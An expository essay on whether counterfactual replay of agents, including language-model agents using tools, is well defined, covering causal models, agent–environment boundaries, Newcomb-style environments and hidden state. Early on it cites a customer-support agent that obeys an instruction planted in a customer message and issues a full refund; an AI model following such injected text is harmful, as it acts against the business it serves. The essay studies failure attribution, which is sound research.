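# Whether counterfactual replay of an agent in an open environment is well defined

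## What it means to run an agent again

Counterfactual replay is a method for studying an agent, a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes. An investigator takes a past run, called the factual run, and restarts the agent from some point in it, either with nothing changed or with one stated change. The investigator then uses the agent's behavior on the rerun as evidence about what it would have done originally. Programmers have long debugged ordinary software this way. More recently, researchers have applied the method to language-model agents, programs in which a language model picks each step and carries it out through tools such as a search engine or a payment system.

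Most of these researchers want to know which step of a failed run went wrong. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier, so it would be a mistake to blame it. Reading the transcript is a poor way to find the decisive step. The best accuracy Shah reports on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, is about 14%. Replay instead tests a step by returning to it, letting the agent decide again, and checking whether the bad outcome still follows. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use a similar comparison for training. They compare the reward an agent received with the reward it would have received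 by acting differently under the same environmental randomness, so that luck isn't mistaken for good judgement.

All of this depends on the phrase "under the same conditions". Its meaning is fairly clear for a chess program on an isolated computer, but for an agent that deals with live websites, other customers and a shared network, it covers several procedures that can give different results. An investigator may pick one without noticing the others.

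### The interaction loop

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, supplies the standard description of an agent at work. In the version that Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, set out, an agent and its environment share a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. After $t$ rounds the history is the sequence

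$$h_t = a_0\,o_1\,a_1\,o_2 \dots a_{t-1}\,o_t .$$

A policy $\lambda$ gives a probability $\lambda(a \mid h)$ for each action after each history, and Abel and colleagues treat the agent as nothing more than its policy. The environment $e$ gives a probability $e(o \mid h, a)$ for each observation after each history and action. Multiplying the two along the way yields the probability of a whole run:

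$$P(h_t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \lambda(a_k \mid h_k)\; e(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k).$$

The vertical bar in the environment's factor is misleading. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and observations, and *AIXIjs* (2017) calls the bar an abuse of notation, because the actions are inputs to the environment, not events to condition on. The environment has a defined response to every action, including actions the agent would never take, so asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently seems to require only changing the action in the formula. The formula also implicitly assumes that, given the history, the action is the only link between the inside of the agent and the environment.

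A history leaves out a great deal. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay question-answering agents in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, and they list internal tool counters and the identity of the search index among the parts of the environment's state that the agent never sees. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish among the visible history, the state of the environment, and the state of the running process, which includes its random number streams. Anything that affects what happens next but is missing from the history counts as hidden state, whether it is in the agent or the environment.

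Two situations can therefore have identical histories and still unfold differently, which affects what a replay estimates. Meng and colleagues restore one saved snapshot of the tools and run two alternative actions from it. They want to estimate an average given the history alone, taken over the hidden states consistent with that history, so one snapshot provides one noisy sample of that average.

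An environment is open when things outside the model and outside the experimenter's control influence it, such as other people, other programs and the clock. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer, for replay experiments. It is about as closed as an environment gets. Its whole state is one data structure and every tool is a deterministic function, so only the agent's sampling varies. Before any test, the software re-executes the recorded actions and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte.

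Even from a restored checkpoint, a rerun can end differently from the original. Canale and Soulis restored each of 143 recorded runs to its first checkpoint and let the agent continue five times from its original action. They kept a failed run if at most one of the five continuations succeeded, and a successful run if at least four did. These criteria excluded 40 of the 143 runs.

In an open environment, the experimenter also can't hold the environment fixed. *ACTER* (2024), a method for explaining the failures of trained agents, starts from the observation that the exact conditions of a car crash are unlikely to recur, since the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles helped to cause it. To repeat the episode with all those processes fixed, the experimenter would need to know how each of them went.

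The agent can also be harder to isolate than the loop suggests. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters to explain the idea. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, seeing only the screen and touching only the controller. Emmy, the embedded agent, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same material as her surroundings.

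*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes Emmy's situation by treating the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) conclude that an agent and its surroundings can be correlated because they share an origin, as when several AI systems come from one base model. Facts about the agent are then evidence about the environment, even though no recorded action passed information between them. This matters for replay because the product formula has no term for such a link.

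### Structural causal models and the three-step counterfactual

Probabilities of runs do not determine what would have happened in a particular run, so the usual tool for that question is a structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the standard definition. The model has ordinary variables, noise variables that stand for factors outside the model, an equation that computes each ordinary variable from its causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Only the noise is random, so once every noise value is fixed, the equations return exactly one course of events. Which factors count as noise depends on what the modeller can observe. A patient's DNA, for example, is noise to a physician who has no access to it, but would be an ordinary variable if the physician had it sequenced.

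A toy clinic from the same work shows what the machinery can do. Let $U$ be a patient's age, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The physician gives treatment 1 to everyone with $U < 0.8$ and treatment 0 to the older patients. Under treatment 0 a patient recovers if $U < 0.4$. Under treatment 1 the cut-off is stricter; take it to be 0.2. Now consider treatment 0 and ask about recovery in three ways:

- Among patients who in fact received treatment 0, what share recovered? None, because all of them have $U \geq 0.8$.
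- If the physician gave treatment 0 to everybody, what share would recover? The answer is 0.4.
- A certain patient received treatment 1 and did not recover. Would treatment 0 have worked? The facts place this patient's $U$ between 0.2 and 0.8, and recovery needs $U < 0.4$, so the chance is $0.2/0.6$, or one third.

Bareinboim and colleagues call these activities seeing, doing and imagining. Only imagining concerns a particular case that already has an outcome, and only it is counterfactual in the strict sense.

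The calculation for the unlucky patient has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to narrow the range of the noise, here from the whole interval to the stretch between 0.2 and 0.8. Action changes one variable by intervention, which means setting it from outside regardless of its usual causes. Here, the patient gets treatment 0 although the physician's rule prescribes treatment 1. Prediction then runs the equations again with the narrowed noise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that this procedure *defines* the counterfactual in such a model, and that the answer depends heavily on how noise enters the model. The procedure assumes that the factual and imagined worlds share their background conditions, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) makes explicit. If the facts determine those conditions completely, the counterfactual has a single value.

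Leaving out abduction changes the question. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the remaining two steps answer a question about doing, meaning what the change brings about in general. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found this error in software that predicts what a car's camera will record after a given manoeuvre. In one of their cases, a red car pulls out of a side street as the test car nears an intersection, and the question is what the camera would have recorded had the test car accelerated. The software receives the new manoeuvre and the footage from before the red car appeared, and produces a plausible video with no red car. Write $H$ for the earlier footage, $F^+$ for what followed and $a'$ for the new manoeuvre. The software computes $p(Y \mid H, a')$, but the answer requires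 $p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+)$.

Zhang and colleagues could check the error because they ran the same simulated world twice. They also limited the horizon to about a second and had the other vehicles follow fixed scripts. On a real road and over a longer horizon, the driver of the red car might have braked.

An agent's run can be modelled the same way. Shah writes it as a structural causal model in which the language model supplies the mechanism behind each action and the tools supply the observations. His method intervenes at one step, then has the language model choose afresh at every later step. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes, whereas the full three-step recipe might have given one alternative history. Both are legitimate to compute, but they answer different questions, and "rerun it from step five" could mean either.

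### When a replay question is well defined

A replay question is well defined when its description picks out exactly one outcome or one probability distribution. A description that falls short usually fits several answers, but it can also fit none. For example, a conditional probability is a ratio, and when the condition has probability zero the ratio is $0/0$, which Meulemans and colleagues mark as undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent has this problem if it is certain that it will not take some action and then uses ordinary conditioning to work out what would follow if it did.

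That is a different objection from saying that nobody can find out the answer. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, and a light then comes on half the time, whichever button it presses. A hidden coin flip might control the light while the buttons do nothing, or the right button might reverse the coin's effect. An experiment that only counts how often the light comes on can't distinguish these mechanisms. But if the agent pressed left and the light came on, then pressing right would have left the light on under the first mechanism and off under the second. The counterfactual has a definite answer under each mechanism, but causal theorists would call it unidentifiable from such data because the data don't show which mechanism is there.

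Sometimes a counterfactual question about an agent is well defined, but the observer lacks the access needed to answer it by replay. In an example from *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), an unknown agent enters a room with two gates, one of them open, and picks up a red reward. The question is what it would have picked up had the other gate been open instead. Someone with access to the internals of the agent and the room could reset the episode, switch the gates and watch. An outsider has to infer the answer to the same question from experience with similar agents. In the paper's model, a single observation is enough to conclude with probability 0.996 that the agent prefers red.

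A question about what an agent would do if run again can be well defined even if its answer is a probability. For a random process, "it would succeed nine times in ten" is a complete answer. The question is not well defined if its wording supports nine times in ten and five times in ten equally well.

### One run, three answers

A small hypothetical example shows this happening. A buying agent must decide whether to order an item from a shop. The stock level $S$ is 1 (in stock) or 0 (sold out), each with probability 1/2, and the agent cannot see it. The agent does have a private cache $M$, a value in its own memory, which equals $S$ nine times in ten because one network feeds both. The agent buys if $M = 1$ and waits if $M = 0$. It succeeds if it buys when the item is in stock or waits when the item is sold out. In the factual run, $M = S = 1$, so the agent bought the item and the purchase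 went through.

Now run the agent again under the same conditions. How likely is it to succeed again?

| What the investigator does | Why | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Restores both the cache and the stock | $M = 1$ and $S = 1$ as before, so the agent buys and the item is there | 1 |
| Redraws the cache and the stock together | The agent succeeds whenever $M = S$ | 0.9 |
| Restores the agent, cache included, and redraws the stock independently | The agent is sure to buy, and the item is there half the time | 0.5 |

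The log records that the agent bought, which it does only if $M = 1$, and that it succeeded, which after buying requires $S = 1$. Anyone who knows the set-up can therefore recover both hidden values from the log with certainty, so ignorance of those values does not explain the spread.

The causal model doesn't single out one row either, because it yields all of them. The three-step recipe gives 1 when nothing is changed at the action step. Omitting abduction gives 0.9. Omitting abduction and also setting $M$ to 1 by intervention, which removes the dependence between the cache and the stock, gives 0.5.

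The right number depends on the question. For someone investigating this particular purchase, it is 1, and for someone asking how the agent usually performs, it is 0.9. The 0.5 describes an agent whose cache is unrelated to the shop it is using. Few people would want to know that, but an investigator who loads a saved agent into a fresh test environment will measure it anyway, and may well report it as the agent's reliability.

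The answers depend on a few choices. One is where to draw the boundary of the agent. If the cache belongs to the agent, restoring the agent restores the cache, but if it belongs to the network, it changes along with the stock. Another is which hidden state to restore, where even a very small omission can matter. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored byte-identical snapshots of a test environment whose tools fail at random. With a failure rate of 0.20, the restored copies diverged from the live run in 20 of 24 states because the snapshots did not record the current position in a stream of random numbers. The investigator also chooses whether to keep the original random outcomes or draw new ones.

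The remaining choice is how the environment responds once the new run departs from the old one. The buying agent acts once and stops, so the table does not need to specify a response. But if the agent had waited, another customer might have taken the last item, the shop might have reordered early, and the next value to reach the cache would have come from a day that is not in the log.

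## Deciding what belongs to the agent and what is held fixed

To replay an agent, an investigator must first decide which parts of the recorded situation count as the agent. The investigator then reruns those parts, possibly with changes, and restores everything else as it was. Without that decision, the instruction to change the agent and keep everything else the same has no definite meaning.

An investigator can draw the boundary between a language-model agent and its environment in several places. The agent may be the model alone, or it may also include the prompt, the saved notes, or the scripts that carry out tool calls. Suppose an agent has filled its notes with wrong prices by step five, and the investigator wants to know whether a newer model would have done better. If the notes belong to the environment, the newer model starts at step five with those notes, but if they belong to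 the agent, it has to write its own, so the replay must start at step one. Both experiments are reasonable, and they could rank the two models differently.

Some boundaries between the agent and the environment are worse than others because of environmental coupling, which is dependence between the agent's internals and the environment that does not pass through the recorded actions and observations. The buying agent's cache was an example, since one network fed both the cache and the shop. A file that two programs can write to is another. When a boundary separates two coupled parts, restoring one while the other varies produces combinations that rarely or never occur in an actual run. Sometimes every boundary that leaves a recognisable agent on one side separates some coupled parts.

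### Copies and missing channels

Demski and Garrabrant argue that embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels. The clearest reason is that a world larger than the agent can contain a copy of it. Suppose two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, run the same source code and have had the same experiences. If the code is deterministic, both robots make the same decision. That decision therefore drives two sets of motors, although no signal passes between the robots. Whether Model 1 controls one robot or both depends on where one draws the boundary around it.

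An investigator who replays Model 1 with a changed program has to decide what to do about Model 2. If the investigator leaves it alone, the two robots no longer share a program, which was the most important fact about them. Changing both means the rest of the world is not held fixed. The decision is harder still when the robots are inexact copies. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent's control over a similar agent should fall off sharply as their correlation weakens, but they don't know how that would work.

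The investigator, unlike Emmy, stands outside the experiment, so paradoxes that arise when an agent predicts its own choice need not arise when the investigator restarts it. The investigator must still separate the agent from the rest of the world, and being outside doesn't guarantee that a clean separation exists. Demski and Garrabrant grant that a decision problem looks easy from outside, because an outsider can treat the result as a function of the agent and try different agents in it. But they regard separating the agent from the world, which the outsider must do first, as most of the work.

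### What a boundary assumes

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, give a precise account of what it takes to separate an agent from its environment. A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W .$$

Here $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of the environment's possible states, and $a \cdot e$ is the world that results when the agent takes option $a$ in state $e$. With finitely many options and states, a frame is a table with a row for each option, a column for each state and a world in each cell. The same set of worlds can have many frames. For example, the agent can be a sports team, with its opponents in the environment, or a single player, with both teammates and opponents in the environment.

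The definition requires a world for every pair of an option and an environment state. Garrabrant and colleagues deliberately include this requirement because they start from an agent that can choose freely among its options. In a replay, the investigator stays in column $e$ of the factual run and moves from row $a$ to row $a'$, so the world $a' \cdot e$ must exist.

We can place the two Emmy robots at a fork in the road and try to treat Model 1 as the agent and Model 2 as its environment.

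| | Model 2 goes left | Model 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 goes left | Both go left | (empty) |
| Model 1 goes right | (empty) | Both go right |

Two cells of the table are empty because two intact copies of one deterministic program never choose differently on the same input. The table is therefore not a Cartesian frame, which requires an outcome in every cell. If both robots went left, the table has no entry for what would have happened had Model 1 gone right while Model 2 still went left.

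An investigator can fill the cell by forcing the action, for example by turning Model 1's wheels to the right by remote control. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the corresponding step in a causal model of two agents who must each decide whether to cooperate. Intervening on the left agent's action leaves the right agent's action unchanged. Forcing Model 1's action yields a definite world, but Model 1 then no longer follows its program.

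The other remedy is to move the boundary between agent and environment. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation, externalizing, that transfers part of an agent's choice to the environment, and a reverse operation, internalizing. Suppose a model's behavior $x$, its memory $y$ and the state $z$ of a shop jointly determine the world through a function $f(x, y, z)$. If the memory starts inside the agent, externalizing it changes the agent's options from pairs $(x, y)$ to values of $x$, and the environment states from values of $z$ to pairs $(y, z)$.

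If some memory $y$ never occurs with some shop state $z$, then $f$ has no value for that pair, and moving the line between the agent and what is held fixed doesn't give it one. The investigator can instead put both coupled parts on one side and list only the pairs that do occur. For the robots, this means treating the shared program as the agent. It then has two options, both robots go left or both go right, and every cell of the frame has a value. But the investigator can no longer use the frame to ask about Model 1 alone.

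Deleting rows or columns doesn't help either. It means that the agent commits to fewer options or the investigator assumes fewer environment states. In the robots' table, the only full rectangles are single cells, which contain no alternative to compare with the factual run.

Frames also show how much of the environment an investigator has to restore. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent may ask for chocolate or not, and the frame has four columns for the snacks that may be available: oranges, apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the only outcome that matters is how much the agent enjoys its snack, and it likes both fruits equally, each orange column duplicates the matching apple column, leaving two distinct columns. The investigator then doesn't need to restore the kind of fruit. Longer runs need more care, because a difference that doesn't matter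 at step five may matter at step nine.

A frame contains no probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave them to future work. In practice, coupling is often a matter of degree, so a replay can fill every cell of the table but in the wrong proportions. The buying agent's cache occasionally disagreed with the stock, so no cell was empty, but an independent redraw made disagreement five times as common.

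### Changing the action and changing the policy

Even without copies, an agent's decision can reach the world indirectly if something in the environment has information about how the agent decides. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined the agent, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one.

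In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is always right, there are two natural ways to test what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. An action change forces the other action at the moment of choice, after the predictor has filled the boxes. A policy change replaces the agent's rule for choosing and restarts from before the prediction.

| Original agent | Factual run (dollars) | Other action forced (dollars) | Policy changed before the prediction (dollars) |
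|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

For the agent that takes one box, changing the action gains 1,000 dollars, while changing the policy loses 999,000 dollars. The result also depends on where the replay restarts. An investigator who installs a new policy after the predictor has filled the boxes gets the result in the middle column, because the boxes still reflect the old policy.

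*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) builds this distinction into the mathematics. In an ordinary decision process, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they also depend directly on the policy. The paper defines the next state and reward even for actions that the policy would never take, so forcing an action and changing the policy both have definite results.

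Their version of Newcomb's problem uses smaller rewards and an agent that may choose at random. Let $p$ be the probability with which its policy takes one box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Taking both pays 15 with probability $p$ and otherwise 5. The expected rewards are

$$R(\text{one box}) = 10p, \qquad R(\text{both}) = 5 + 10p .$$

At any fixed $p$, switching the action to both boxes gains 5. The average reward of the policy as a whole is

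$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p ,$$

which rises from 5 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that always takes one. Each action change favors two boxes, and each policy change in the direction of one box is an improvement.

Bell and colleagues study agents that learn by trial and error, estimating the value of each action under their current policy and favoring the best. They prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, it takes only actions that are best given that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always to take both boxes, which earns 5 when 10 was available. The learner occasionally experiments by changing single actions, and this leads it to the worse policy. An investigator who chose between policies by changing single actions in replay would make the same mistake.

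Bell and colleagues give a more ordinary example than a predictor that never errs. Suppose a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they treat the car the same way on both kinds of day, and careful driving gives better results. Then the manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them, as people have reportedly done to real autonomous cars. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, but not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

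Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about exploration, using the example of an applicant for a security guard job. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not predict a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, or may not think a single theft worth punishing, but would reject an applicant that stole routinely.

The interaction formula from the previous section doesn't let the environment respond to the policy. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that, as a result, a theory that requires a probability for each observation given each action can't properly represent Newcomb's problem, since it isn't clear what the probability should be. In the version above, the expected reward for taking one box could be anything from 0 to 10, depending on $p$.

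A causal diagram can distinguish a change of action from a change of policy if it includes a separate variable for the agent's decision rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) draws the decision and the decision rule as different variables. Intervening on the decision leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes a related distinction between the physical fact of how the agent's body behaves and the logical fact of how its decision function behaves. Philosophers disagree about which of these a rational agent should imagine changing, but an investigator doesn't have to settle that dispute. Finding the step that ruined a run usually calls for changing an action, while predicting how a modified agent will perform in use calls for changing the policy.

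### Environments that simulate the agent

An environment may respond to more than the probabilities of the agent's next action. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that run a copy of the agent to determine what it would do in situations it has not encountered. These extended environments compute their next output from both the history and the agent, whereas ordinary environments use only the history. Two agents can therefore take identical actions in an extended environment and receive different rewards.

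In one of their examples, Tempting Button, the agent sees a button on a quarter of the turns. It earns 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it does not. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent's action makes no difference. The environment simulates a copy of the agent to determine whether it would push a button if there were one, then deducts 1 if it would and adds 1 if it would not. An agent that always pushes averages $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$ per turn, and one that never pushes averages $+0.5$. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each, and all four lost between 0.24 and 0.50 per turn on average.

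The log of such a run would mislead anyone who replayed it one action at a time. On a turn without a button, it shows an action followed by a penalty. The penalty depends on the agent, but through a choice that it did not face on that turn. Replacing the action therefore leaves the penalty in place, and the investigator might mistake the penalty for bad luck.

Alexander and colleagues argue that an investigator can't replace simulated copies by sending the agent down one path, rewinding the environment, and sending it down another, because the agent remembers the first path. Its memories may change what it does on the second, so the result can differ from sending it down the second path straight away. An investigator who restores a website but lets the agent keep its notes from the first attempt has the same problem, because the agent now has more experience than the one in the factual run.

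Their software therefore gives the environment separate copies of the agent, which it can train and query without disturbing the real agent. For this to work, copies made during the same program run and trained identically must act identically. If the agent uses random numbers, the copies can all read them from one fixed list. The copies also must not affect the real agent. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads and writes files on disk, whose simulated copy might change a file that the real agent later opens.

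A construction in the same work, which Alexander and colleagues designed for another purpose, raises a further difficulty for action changes. It modifies any deterministic agent so that, before each step, the new agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If so, it behaves like the original. If not, it repeats its first action forever. They prove that the two agents behave identically in any ordinary environment. But if an investigator forces an action at step three that the agent would not have taken, the original carries on while the new agent repeats its first action from then on. The investigator therefore can't tell from ordinary logs which agent is running.

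Nobody is likely to deploy an agent with exactly this check, but a language-model agent receives its own earlier actions as part of its input, and its next step could depend on whether one of them looks out of place. Replay with a forced action shows how the agent responds to that intervention, but it may not predict well what the agent would do after choosing the same action itself.

### When a practical boundary is good enough

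An engineer could fairly reply that most software never encounters a predictor or a copy of itself. Its builders gave it an interface that takes in text and puts out tool calls, and they can usually copy what lies on either side. Bell and colleagues themselves think that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike, since most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond to the car's actions and not directly to its policy. OpsWorld, the simulated retailer from the previous section, shows that people can deliberately build a test environment with a clean boundary.

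This reply is right about much everyday debugging. The missing-channels argument shows that there is no natural boundary, but a replay needs only one that is good enough for the question and the period being studied, which depends on several conditions.

If the investigator means to vary one side while restoring the other, the agent's internals must carry no extra information about what the environment will do next. Writing $m_k$ for the internal state at step $k$, the condition is

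$$P(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k, m_k) = P(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k).$$

The buying agent does not meet this condition, because its cache predicts whether a purchase will go through. Restoring the agent and the environment together avoids the problem at the restart, but if an unrecorded link between them stays open, the problem can return at a later step.

The environment must also respond only to the agent's actions, unless the investigator wants to change only an action and everything that depends on the policy was settled before the restart. The rerun must not share anything writable with the original run or with concurrent reruns.

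Whether these conditions hold can change even if the agent doesn't. In the driving example, the boundary was sound for a single test car but failed once there were enough such cars for other drivers to learn their habits. Similarly, an agent that negotiates with strangers may have a sound boundary until some of those strangers are agents running on the same base model. The practical reply is weakest for agents that many people use, because others have reason to study and copy them.

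### Drawing the line and testing it

The following procedure turns these conditions into checks that an investigator can make before trusting a replay.

1. Write the question as an action change or a policy change, and name the step at which the change takes effect. For a policy change, restart before anything in the environment could have learned about the old policy.
2. List every component whose state can vary, including saved notes, caches, open sessions, files, other programs and other copies of the agent. Assign each one to the agent or to the environment.
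3. Look for links across the line that bypass the recorded actions and observations. Put both ends of each link on one side, record the link as an action or observation, or cut it, for instance by giving the rerun its own disk.
4. Cross the halves of two recorded runs that have the same history so far. Pair the agent state from each run with the environment state from the other, and see whether both pairs work. If the agent holds a session key that the restored server never issued, that cell of the table is empty. A pair that runs without errors may still be one that would hardly ever occur. So take many runs with matching histories and actions, and check whether the agent's internal state helps to predict the next observation.
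5. Reach the same action by two routes. In some runs, force it on the original agent. In others, use an agent whose own policy leads to it, and install that agent early enough for the environment to respond. If the histories match and the results still differ by more than chance would explain, the environment is responding to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 1,001,000 dollars by one route and 1,000 by the other. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the two policies may differ only in ways that this environment ignores.
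6. If a check fails, enlarge the part that reruns and test again. A shared cache may have to come inside the line, then the network that feeds it, then the shop. If the line ends up around the whole system, the replay can still show what the system would do, but it can no longer attribute the result to the agent alone.

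## Recovering the hidden state

After deciding what belongs to the agent, the investigator has to restore the rest of the world to its state at the restart. The log is a poor guide to that state because it leaves out the hidden part. Suppose two agents search a shop's website for a lamp, and both see a page that reads "1 left". In the first case anyone can still order the lamp, but in the second another customer is already typing in her card number. The two logs are identical, but only the first agent is sure to get the lamp.

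An investigator can infer the hidden state from the record after the run, or save a copy during the run and restore it later. Inference requires a model of the environment, and copying requires access to the environment during the run.

### Inferring the state from the record

The usual model for inference is a partially observable Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state $s_t$ that the agent can't see. The next state depends only on the current state, the agent's action and chance, and each observation depends on the state. The agent's policy selects actions based only on the history of observations and actions.

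Suppose the factual run produced the history $h_n$, and the investigator wants to know how likely a different history $h'_m$ would have been. The two histories agree for the first $t$ rounds, which make up $h_t$, and then the actions differ. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, whose paper *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) compares environments by their answers to such questions, defined the probability as

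$$P(h'_m \text{ in place of } h_n) = \sum_s e(s_t = s \mid h_n)\; e(h'_m \mid h_t,\, s_t = s).$$

The first factor weights each hidden state by its probability given the factual history. The second is the probability of the observations in the alternative history $h'_m$ if the environment starts from that state and the agent takes the actions in $h'_m$. The formula contains no policy, because $h'_m$ already lists the actions.

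The weights use the whole factual history, including what happened after step $t$, because later observations often reveal an earlier state. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. Suppose a colorblind person presses A, and we want the probability that B would have opened the door. If the record stops at the press, the formula gives $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. If the record also shows the door opening, the light must have been red, so the probability is 0.

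Armstrong's formula recovers the hidden state at step $t$ but draws later chance events afresh, even if the log contains evidence about them. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) instead uses all the observations to draw many samples of the entire hidden path. It builds a separate counterfactual model for each sampled path, simulates every model, and averages the results.

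### When the action is evidence

The buying agent from the first section shows how much the answer depends on the weights. The item is in stock half the time, and the cache that determines whether the agent buys matches the stock nine times in ten. In the factual run, the item was in stock. We can stop that run just after the agent buys, before the outcome is known, and ask how likely the agent would have been to succeed by waiting, which works only if the item is sold out.

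| What the investigator does about the stock | Chance that the item is in stock | Chance that waiting succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Restores its true value | 1 | 0 |
| Infers it from the purchase | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Redraws it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two rows give answers to the same question, based on different information. Someone with a copy of the shop's state can see that waiting would have failed. If they had only the log, they would know that this agent buys mostly when the item is there, and the right probability that waiting would have worked would be 0.1, because waiting would have failed in nine out of ten purchases that look the same in the log. The third row leaves out the evidence from this run, so it describes a shop chosen without regard to it.

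Armstrong's formula, applied exactly as he set it up, gives 0.5. By Bayes' rule, an action $a$ changes the probability of a hidden state $s$ according to

$$P(s \mid h, a) = \frac{P(s \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, s')}.$$

In a standard partially observable process, the policy depends only on the history, so $P(a \mid h, s)$ is the same for every $s$ and cancels. The action then adds no evidence about the state beyond the history. The buying agent is different because its cache couples it to the shop. It buys with probability 0.9 when the item is in stock and 0.1 when it isn't, so a purchase raises the probability of stock from 0.5 to 0.9. To get this result, the investigator must take the weights from a joint model of the agent and the environment, not from a model of the environment alone.

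Similarly, in the door example, if the person who pressed A can see colors, knows how the buttons work and wants to get through, we can infer from the press that the light was red. Pressing B would then have had no chance of opening the door. If the person is colorblind, the log contains the same press, but pressing B would have had a 0.4 chance.

Gasse and colleagues use the term "privileged setting" for the case where the actor has hidden information, and they use driving to show how it can mislead a program that learns from recordings. Human drivers brake when they see someone about to cross, before the person enters the car camera's view. A program that learns from the footage may infer that braking makes pedestrians appear, and that never braking avoids hitting them. Language-model agents can be privileged too. If an agent skips a price check because an unlogged cache already holds the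 price, the skipped check is evidence about what the cache contains.

Much of the technical literature assumes that the agent has no hidden state beyond its observation history. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), which uses structural causal models to search for better policies, the agent chooses based on that history. This assumption is reasonable for a program whose inputs the experimenter controls, but the investigator has to check it for an agent with its own caches, sessions and background processes.

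### What a saved state buys

Saving the state during the run avoids having to infer it from the text of the history. Meng and colleagues, whose question-answering agents appeared in the first section, save a snapshot before each action. The snapshot includes the tool counters and index identity, which the agent never sees, as well as buffers and the states of the random number generators.

Their derivation shows what the restored runs measure. Let $V(s, h, a)$ be the expected final score when the agent takes action $a$ from hidden state $s$ and then continues as usual. Meng and colleagues draw the alternative action at random from options that depend only on the visible history, but a single fixed alternative $b$ is enough to show the idea. Restoring the snapshot twice and running $a$ and $b$ gives a difference in score, $D$. Averaged over all the runs in which the agent had history $h$ and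 chose $a$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid h, a] = \sum_s P(s \mid h, a)\,\bigl[V(s, h, a) - V(s, h, b)\bigr].$$

They then assume that the agent's choice is independent of the hidden state given the history, so that $P(s \mid h, a) = P(s \mid h)$. Under that assumption, the average difference is the expected gain from choosing $a$ over $b$ for an agent that knows only $h$.

Restoring one snapshot repeatedly measures only what the choice was worth in that particular situation. Someone investigating a single failed run usually wants to know just that. Training requires the average over all the situations that share a history, because the agent can't tell them apart. But long text histories rarely repeat exactly, so there will often be only one snapshot for each history, and replaying from it, however many times, can't show how the other hidden states would have turned out.

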